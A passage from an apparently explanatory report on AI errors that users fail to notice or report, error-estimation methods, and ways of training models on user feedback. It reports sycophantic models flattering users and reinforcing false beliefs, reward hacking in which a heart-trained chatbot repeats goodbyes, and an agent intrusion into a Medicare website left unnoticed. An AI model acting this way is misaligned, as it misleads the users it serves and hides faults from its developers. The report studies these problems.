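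Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under this rule it makes sense to bid exactly what an attempt seems to be worth, because a lower bid may miss a good price and a higher one may lead to paying too much.

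The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Seeing more errors reduced use, as the researchers had predicted, but only modestly. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, an attempt would be worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, a drop of $0.20 from the first group to the last, while the bids fell by only $0.06. Participants may also have bid cautiously because they had to write the instructions themselves and could not be sure of doing it well.

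Participants who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on complex diagrams bid $0.25, a difference small enough to be chance. Nobody could have worked out from the bids alone which diagrams the tool got wrong. Similarly, when people use a product less, its developer cannot tell from the drop in use what went wrong.

The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, and an exploratory analysis suggests that this may be true of some people. Among participants who had seen five failures on simple diagrams, those who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid about $0.09 less than the others. Participants saw both the intended diagram and the tool's result, which made errors unusually easy to notice, but they had no way to report them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would have reported the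 errors if they could.

Outside an experiment, people may also leave for reasons unrelated to errors. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described developers' loyalty to Claude Code as strained by the weeks of poor performance, Anthropic's slow response to complaints, and changes that some users regarded as hidden price rises. A cancelled subscription could reflect any of these. Sales growth can also hide the loss of users, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion.

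### What a report adds

Unlike a departure, a report can tell the developer what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this helps in their 2026 experiments with planted errors. They took answers by o3, a strong OpenAI model, to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then made four faulty copies of each answer, with a different kind of error in each:

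- It reversed a cause and its effect, for example by claiming that higher interest rates had caused inflation when inflation had caused the higher rates.
- It left out an essential detail, as in the database command that deleted every account.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, for example by allowing an installation only for users who are not administrators.

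The researchers checked 64 of these answers by hand, and 92.2% were wrong in the way they had intended. Only 59.4% of 32 creative-writing answers were wrong in the intended way, so the main results leave out creative writing.

The model that planted each error also wrote the simulated user's comment, with exact information about what was wrong and how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then each revised every faulty answer with and without the comment. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 comments from real conversations. They excluded comments that expressed only a personal preference and used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each revision fixed the problem.

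| Source of the error | Revising model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Net share of the remaining errors that the comment removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For the small model on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, which makes the gain slightly smaller. The large model fixed most planted errors without help, but it had been asked to improve the answer, and a user who receives a faulty answer doesn't get that second attempt.

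The results from real conversations are less reliable. When annotators checked samples of the automatic verdicts by hand, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real ones, not far above chance. The verdict on a real conversation also depended on whether the revision did what the user's comment asked. A model that had read the comment would do well on that test even if the user was mistaken, so part of the gain may come from following the comment rather than correcting an error.

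Less informative comments helped less. When a comment gave the solution, the share of planted errors that were fixed rose by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. The gains were about 6 and 17 points when the comment only described the problem, and 3 and 10 when it said only that the answer was wrong. Many real comments resemble this last kind. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, the large model did 5 points worse after being told only that the answer was wrong than with no comment, but that test used only 100 questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

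A developer that relies on LLM judges could miss the improvement. The large model fixed 205 planted errors with the comment but not without it. In those cases, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time, preferred the answer that was still wrong 39.0% of the time, and called the rest ties. For the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer in about 81% of 574 cases. On real conversations, it scored 54% on the small model's revisions and 34% on the large model's, though the weak kappa applies to both figures.

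The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else had changed, preferring the original answer to its faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time. But two separate revisions differ in many ways, and those made without a comment had more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. Judges also had more trouble with errors that a model could not find by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where the small model could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where the small model had needed the comment.

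Mistakes in the automatic check could explain part of the judge's failure. If the check wrongly marked 2% of successful repairs as failures (a hypothetical figure), the judge would have had no wrong answer to reject in about 35 of the 205 cases. Leaving out those cases would raise its score only to about 60%.

The same model was much more reliable at recognising a repair when the researchers told it what the error was. A developer that tests a fix with an LLM judge could therefore show the judge the user's report as well as the two answers. Liu and colleagues had earlier concluded that user feedback was a noisy signal to learn from, after a reward model gave lower scores to revisions that used the feedback than to answers written from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that much of the apparent noise came from the scoring.

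## Errors that users seldom or never report

Some errors produce almost no user reports because nearly everyone who encounters them fails to meet the same one of the five conditions for reporting. Depending on the error, users can't see it, can't judge it or don't mind it, and a better feedback form wouldn't change that. Most of the evidence about such errors comes from people who looked for them, such as fact-checkers, psychologists, judges and developers searching their own logs.

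### Falsehoods outside the user's knowledge

People often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know it, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer. If the answer also sounds right, they have little reason to check it.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people recruited online in 75 countries described how they wanted AI models to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, more than twice as often as any other quality. The researchers also randomly picked 50 of the participants' conversations with various models and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 answers contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error.

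Most of the errors were plausible. Numbers were slightly off, or the model credited a real author with a book that doesn't exist. Some were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica repeat. Two concerned health, including one that understated how many women in the United States die as a result of pregnancy. In two cases a user who could choose between several answers picked the one with the most mistakes, so the feedback favoured the errors. The only user who caught the model inventing things was an expert on Italian comics who had set out to test it. Another user dismissed correct answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda, and a report from that person would have been wrong.

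With only 12 answers, the true share with errors could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The conversations also date from 2023, so the figure is a poor estimate of current error rates. The users' reactions are more informative.

People might still learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable, even if they miss its individual errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their own answers. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it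 always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the correct answer after each question? | Came round to an adviser that had always been right | Came round to an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

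Experiment 1 had 123 participants and experiment 2 had 128, including some whose adviser had been right half the time. In both, the fifth question was the one the participant felt least sure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 3, with 420 participants, was a stricter test. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and only about 3% would have switched by chance. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, and the researchers randomly assigned people to learn the correct answers or not. Among the 97 people who talked to an adviser without learning the answers, the gap between 48% and 38% was small enough to be chance, so a record of constant error did not clearly help or harm the adviser.

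Participants without feedback had some sense that something was wrong. In experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also accepted fewer of its arguments on the first four questions, which they felt sure about. By the fifth question, they relied on it as much as the others relied on theirs.

People who knew more were better at telling true arguments from false ones. When the researchers combined all four experiments, they estimated that people who were 50% confident in their first answer accepted true and false arguments at rates about one percentage point apart. Among people who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points, mostly because those whose first answer was right were harder to talk out of it.

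Unlike ordinary chatbots, these advisers were instructed to persuade, and the participants were not allowed to look anything up. The participants in the first three experiments were students. The experiments did not measure whether people would report errors, but people who have accepted a false answer see no error to report.

### Warnings and checking

Many people now use language models through a company's or hospital's own chatbot, and may treat its answers as the organisation's. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI. It distinguishes scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

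How often people rely on wrong answers doesn't show how many of them could have reported the errors. Someone who ignores a wrong answer may have checked it, may distrust chatbots in general, or may have preferred their own idea. Only the person who checked could tell the developer what was wrong.

The remedies that are easiest to add seem to be the weakest. In a randomised trial with medical students, the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how often they took its advice on diagnoses. Another experiment made people trust AI less as a source but did not significantly reduce the effect of particular false claims on their thinking. A third, with 400 people, tested a warning, highlighting of doubtful words, and a format that made readers work out the answer themselves. Each reduced excessive reliance in some settings, but they mostly failed to make people better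 at telling good advice from bad.

People dealt with errors better when checking was easier. They relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. They also found more errors, in three kinds of task, when they had a description of where a particular system tends to fail. None of the studies compared topics within one experiment, so we can't tell from them whether people check medical claims more carefully than travel advice. Most also took place outside the setting that interests Blanchard and colleagues, because field studies of organisations' own chatbots are rare.

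### Omissions

Users will notice an omission only if they already know what the answer should have contained, whereas a false statement is at least there for them to doubt. For example, someone who asks how to end a lease early may get correct instructions that leave out the notice period, and every sentence they check will be true.

An omission can be harder to notice in a fuller answer than in a short one. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, when answers came with explanations, people rated them more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions, and relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. The reviewers suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways a user might discover what is missing.

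Information can also go missing between the user and the model. A trial gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely conditions and decide what to do. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. If a user leaves out a symptom and the model does not ask about it, neither has a reason to correct the answer. A user who goes away with the wrong condition in mind doesn't know there is anything to report, and a developer that looked only at the models' own scores would have expected good results.

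Omissions are also hard for researchers to count, because they need a list of what a complete answer would contain. Advice about quarrels provides one measurable example. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a model set up to flatter its users was less likely than a more critical version to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. This finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

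### Answers the user likes

In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel of their own for eight rounds with either the flattering or the critical version of the model. Afterwards, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got the critical version, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Each person talked to only one version, as they would outside an experiment, so they could not compare its advice with the other version's.

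*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the finished study published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people. One conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. According to The Decoder, giving the model a neutral tone made no difference, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

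*Who's in Charge?* searched real conversations for cases where Claude might have led users to false beliefs, made moral judgements for them, or steered them towards actions that did not fit their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users often asked for this kind of answer, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do", and seldom argued with it.

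The ratings come only from people who chose to click, and a thumbs-up may reflect something else in the conversation, such as a well-written letter. But if a developer looks for problems by sorting conversations by thumbs-down, conversations with errors that users rated thumbs-up will be near the bottom of the list. A/B tests have the same weakness. GPT-4o's flattering update, for example, had a favourable A/B test.

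### Harm to others and late harm

An error may go unreported because it harms someone other than the user. For example, a chatbot's advice may lead a user not to apologize after a quarrel. The user is pleased with the advice and has no reason to complain, while the other person, who loses the apology, can't see the conversation or rate the response.

Other users are harmed themselves but find out later. Jones and colleagues describe three reasons why users may struggle to tell whether an answer was good. The evidence may be delayed, as with advice on money, diet or careers. It may be confounded, because a rejected job application has many possible causes besides the letter the chatbot wrote. Or it may never come, as with questions about history, politics or other people's motives that are never settled. By the time someone regrets a financial decision, they may not remember which answer led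 to it, and the developer may have deleted the conversation.

*Who's in Charge?* shows how much feedback depends on when users recognize an error. The researchers found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, then regretted it and told Claude so, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". In another 50 or so cases, people had come to believe elaborate false stories, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them, and seemed to have acted on them. Some had ended relationships or lost money. Most people in this second group still held their false beliefs, and some thanked Claude.

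The method could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. It would miss people who recognised the harm a month later or were too embarrassed to go back. The researchers found no confirmed cases of people adopting moral judgements that weren't their own, but they warn that this is weak evidence, because people can do this without realising it.

Late harm sometimes comes to light through a legal claim, as it did with Air Canada's website chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site.

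### Invented citations in court

Courts provide unusually good evidence about errors that users miss, because other people have a reason to check the user's work. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases may receive several that do not exist, with realistic names and dates. If the lawyer does not look them up, the opposing side or the judge may, and the judge may then describe the error in a published decision. Mata v. Avianca, the case that first made the problem widely known, involved ChatGPT and ended in sanctions in a New York federal court in June 2023.

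Hallucinations also occur in legal research products that retrieve real documents and write answers from them, although such products should make up less. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these products.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. An early description quoted by the research blog beSpacific gave 121 cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an estimated total of 712 by the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. Blanchard and colleagues give 1,434 for 14 May 2026. The legal technology company Vaquill reported 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The database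 has therefore grown by about five cases a day since the end of 2025.

That rate can't show whether lawyers are submitting more invented citations, because it would also rise if judges checked citations or wrote about the problem more often, or if more readers sent Charlotin cases. An invented citation enters the database only if the person filing it doesn't catch it, someone looks it up, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. He describes the full set of fake citations as "necessarily wider" than his list. For example, a news report described a lawyer facing questions in court about hallucinations in his brief. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, left the case out because there was no written opinion yet.

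The database probably also contains mainly the errors that are easiest to prove. Anyone with a legal search engine can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the judgment to find out that the chatbot misstated the decision in a real case.

Little of this reaches the developer in a usable form. On 6 May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over one invented case and ordered further legal training. Charlotin's entry lists the AI tool only as "implied", so a developer reading it could not tell whether its own model had made the error, or find the conversation. Courts hold the lawyer responsible for not checking, which may also make lawyers reluctant to volunteer the details.

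### Patterns across many conversations

Some faults are visible only when many answers are compared. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot advises women to ask for salaries that are on average 3% lower than those it suggests to men with the same experience. Each user sees one reasonable number. If the suggestions normally vary by about 10% between conversations, even a user who compared notes with a friend couldn't detect the bias. A developer who compared 200 answers to women with 200 to men would find a difference of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

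Sycophancy often goes unreported. Advice that takes the user's side may be correct, and personal questions seldom have an agreed answer, so neither the user nor the developer can easily judge a single reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared models' replies with votes on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Any one of those verdicts could be defended, and the forum's voters probably reflect American norms, but differences in taste can't easily explain disagreement in about half the cases. Across the whole *Science* study, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

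A pattern can also develop slowly within one long conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, most conversations that risked distorting the user's view of reality escalated as they went on. Users asked for confirmation, Claude supplied it, and they built on it in the next message. A user who has agreed to each small step may not see any of them as a mistake to report.

Severe cases of this were rare, at fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would still have up to 1,000 cases daily. To find them, the researchers had to use automated classifiers to read 1.5 million conversations, and the classifiers made mistakes. When the researchers searched for people who treated Claude as an authority over them, the second-largest group was people doing the opposite, such as making Claude call them "Master".

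### Work that nobody reads

People normally read a chatbot's answer, but someone who asks an AI agent to reorganise a program may receive changes to dozens of files and check only whether the program still runs. People may also check too little on short tasks. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised articles and planned a trip with a model whose answers contained planted, plausible false information. Those who relied too much on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs without reading the task properly. Some hesitated over the false information but still accepted it.

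In code, the delay depends on how often anything triggers the defect. If a program runs r times a day and the defect shows on a share p of runs, the average wait until it first appears is

T = 1 / (r × p)

If a hypothetical program runs 50 times a day and has a defect that shows once in 20,000 runs, the defect takes an average of 400 days to first appear. The chance that it is still hidden after t days is about e^(−t/400), or 40% after a year.

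As with the dated incidents, the average time to discovery would be too short if it included only the defects found so far. After a year, it would be about 155 days instead of 400.

When the defect does appear, the person who encounters it may not be the one who used the agent, and other programmers may have edited the file in the meantime. That person will naturally complain to the program's maintainer, who fixes the code, and the AI developer never hears about it. An agent's unwanted actions can also stay hidden when no person is following its work, as with the intrusion into Australia's Medicare website that went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for weeks.

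### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A developer can estimate how many faults remain unseen by checking how many of the same faults two independent searches find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations, by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many are caught again in a second.

Suppose users' reports reveal 60 faults in a product, an audit by staff reveals 40, and 24 faults are on both lists. The audit found 24 of the users' 60, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all the other faults, then its 40 finds are also 40% of the total, so there are 100 faults. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ for the number each search found, m for the number both found and N for the total,

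m / n₁ = n₂ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different faults, which leaves 24 that neither search found. Chance affects the result, since the overlap could easily have been 20 or 30. The standard error of the total is roughly

√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) / m³) = 10

so the estimate is compatible with anything from about 80 to 120 faults.

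The calculation also depends on record-keeping. If staff don't notice that a user's complaint about "made-up sources" and an auditor's entry about a faulty search tool describe the same fault, m will be too small and the estimated total too large. The same happens if engineers repair the reported faults before the audit begins, because auditors can no longer find them.

A more serious problem is that some faults are hard for everyone to find. In the next example, also invented, the product has 100 faults that are easy to find and 100 that are hard. The searches are independent within each group.

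| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by users | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found by the audit | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by both | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The estimate is 100 × 70 / 50 = 140. The two lists contain 120 different faults, so the developer would conclude that about 20 remain, when 80 actually do. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy faults, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

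If a and b are the chances that users and the audit will find a given fault, the method gives approximately

N × (average of a) × (average of b) / (average of a × b)

When the same faults are hard for both searches to find, the average of a × b is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate is too low. Faults that neither search can find don't change the estimate. If the first example's product had 50 more such faults, users would still find 60 and the audit 40, with 24 found by both, and the estimate would still be 100. A false statistic that also appears in a respected encyclopaedia may be such a fault, because both the user and the fact-checker could accept it.

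The estimate is too high when the searches tend to find different kinds of error. If users mostly report slow answers and auditors mostly look for invented citations, the overlap might be only 6, and the formula would give 400.

When the number of errors is estimated by comparing user reports with an audit, only one of the two searches needs to have the same chance of finding every error. An audit comes close to this if it counts individual wrong answers instead of kinds of fault, picks at random from all the model's answers, and has specialists check each one thoroughly. It then doesn't matter that users notice only the easy errors. The audit also measures how often users report errors, because the developer can look up which of the wrong answers had drawn a complaint.

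If a developer has no user reports of an error, the error may not exist, or thousands of people may have encountered it without noticing. The developer can only distinguish these cases with a search that doesn't depend on user reports, such as a random audit, a scan of the logs or a court's check of citations.

Even then, "never" is a limit that the evidence approaches. If an audit finds n examples of an error and users reported none of them, the true reporting rate r could still be as high as the value that solves

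(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

if the developer accepts a 5% risk of being wrong. This is approximately 3/n. With 300 unreported examples, the developer can say that users report fewer than about 1% of such errors, and it would take 3,000 to bring that down to 0.1%. The same rule applies to the audit itself. If specialists check 10,000 random answers and find no errors of a certain kind, such errors could still be present in up to about 3 answers in every 10,000, or in more if they are of a kind the specialists would not recognise.

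## How user feedback is turned into training

Developers can use the feedback they receive to change a model's weights, and researchers and companies have published four main ways to do this. Developers can train a reward model on users' ratings and use its scores in RL. They can have a model rewrite the answers that users complained about, then train on the rewrites. They can train the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. Or they can retrain the model every few hours on users' responses to the current version.

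All four start from a record of the conversation up to the latest request (x), the model's answer (y) and what the user did next (o), such as clicking something, sending another message or changing some code.

### Scoring answers by users' ratings

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, on heart emojis, which users can add by holding a finger on an answer. Users do this for only about 0.1% of answers. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since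 people who enjoy the chatbot will probably both click hearts and come back.

A model trained on the raw log could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting that an answer would get no heart. The researchers therefore built a set of a million answers in which 10% had hearts. At the normal rate, the chatbot has to give about 100 million answers to collect that many. They then trained a small language model to read an answer and up to ten earlier turns, and to output a number p, its estimate that the answer would get a heart. Training minimised

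−[h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

where h is 1 if the user clicked a heart and 0 if not. Hearts are about 100 times as common in the training set as in real use, so p overstates the true probability, but a higher p still means that a heart is more likely. Given one answer with a heart and one without, from conversations that took place after the training data ended, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

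Meta could use this reward model as an offline evaluation. The researchers used it to score the responses of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 requests. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each had produced in A/B tests.

They also used it in training, alongside one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both trained on the choices of paid annotators:

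R = 0.7 × r(helpfulness) + 0.3 × r(safety) + w × r(hearts)

Each reward model scored answers to its own set of requests, so the sum combines three training tasks rather than three scores for one answer. For each request, a larger language model wrote four answers, and training shifted it towards the highest-scoring one while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. Each training run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. The researchers tried three values of w and compared the resulting models in an A/B test with at least a million requests each.

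| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase at w = 0.3 is too large to be chance. At w = 0.1, it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats requests as independent, although one person may send many.

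Training on hearts made the answers more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. People often click a heart to end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the word spread. At w = 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, which also cut the number of follow-up questions by about half in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

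The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. For example, it would be unlikely to reduce calculator hacking, since an answer based on a faked search can be as friendly as one based on a real one. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

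### Writing a better answer from the complaint

A heart shows only that a user liked an answer, whereas a complaint may describe what was wrong with it. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from the content of complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the faulty answer and the user's complaint, and had it write a new answer. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same requests without seeing the complaint, as well as requests picked at random. They then used SFT to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

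A fourth version of the training used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. A method called KTO made praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely, without using any new answers.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 WildBench questions, which are longer and harder and come from real users. The two benchmarks use different scales, and WildBench scores can be negative. The table gives the results for the models trained on WildChat data.

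| Training answers | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, long questions | Mistral, long questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
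| New answers to criticised requests, with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows differ only in whether GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint. Seeing it raised the scores of both Vicuna and Mistral on short questions and lowered them on long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its original score. With data from LMSYS, seeing the complaint raised only Vicuna's score on short questions and again lowered both models' scores on long ones. Mistral also improved when the requests were random, so most of its large improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

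Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those questions less closely. The training makes this likely because, after a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta. The scoring may also be part of the problem, since LLM judges sometimes prefer an answer that still contains the error the user pointed out.

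Meta's method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* deals with some of these problems. GPT-4o sorted the user messages in WildChat and classed 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request, with some feedback included. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, then used the feedback to rewrite each answer. A language model also summarised each user's preferences from their earlier conversations, and the researchers put this summary in the prompt during training. The model can then learn, for example, to give vegan recipes to people who usually want them.

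Instead of imitating the rewrite, the model learned to prefer it to the original answer, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. With y⁺ for the rewrite and y⁻ for the original answer, training maximises

log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

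where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β sets how strongly each pair counts. Before training both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. If the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the original answer half as likely, σ rises to 0.8 with β = 1. SFT on the same rewrites worked less well, which the researchers put down to the lack of examples of what to avoid.

OpenAI's o3 model judged whether users would prefer the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The test used conversations from 100 WildChat users that took place after the ones used to infer their preferences. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the complaint raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites made with the complaint raised it to 52.0%. The complaints therefore account for less than a third of the gain. On two standard benchmarks, they added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Ten people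 also judged 50 answers each, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

Most of the gain depended on filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality data. Training raised the share of comparisons won by about 23 points with this filtering, but by only about 2.5 points without it. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, so some of the users' complaints may not fit the answers they were paired with.

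The method can also correct factual errors if the user can find them. Since no public collection of real conversations about hard mathematics exists, the researchers simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without giving the right one. Training on 10,000 such cases raised the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistake was because human annotators had already marked it, but a real user who needs help with a problem often can't find it.

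### Using the user's own correction

Programmers often correct a suggestion by writing the code themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses these corrections to train the model that suggests code in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding tool. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, then takes the code now between the two recorded pieces. A language model cuts this down to the part the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and a further check removes samples with faulty code or passwords. The suggestion model is then trained by SFT on the remaining samples to produce the needed code straight away.

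Tencent's internal tool had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each. The main training set of 50,000 samples equals less than 2% of one day's requests, so the team could be selective. Over five months, while the team improved its filters, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside Tencent accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the older model and 37.6% from the new one, so the improvement was not limited to Tencent's own programmers. The internal figures compare different months, and other changes in that time may have contributed to the rise.

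A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. About one in eleven training samples taught the model to suggest nothing, for example when the programmer was only moving around the file. The share of all code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a much smaller increase than in the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with Copilot. Training for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code.

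Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn.

### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training on conversations without sorting the feedback or writing new answers. The method compares the probabilities that the same model assigns to an answer with and without seeing the user's next message.

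Suppose a user asks the model to say only whether water is wet, with YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. The researchers add this objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future user message, and calculate how likely each word of the old answer now is. For each token yᵢ they compute

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

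If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.03 once the model has seen the objection (invented figures), A is log 0.05, or about −3.0, and training makes the comma less likely there. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.7 to 0.9, A is about +0.25, and training makes it slightly more likely. The model therefore keeps the correct part of its answer and learns to stop sooner.

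In full, training minimises

L = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, o, earlier tokens))

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p / q), and is zero when p and q are the same. At each update the researchers hold the second set fixed, so the model without the message moves towards the model with it and not the other way round. They call this self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

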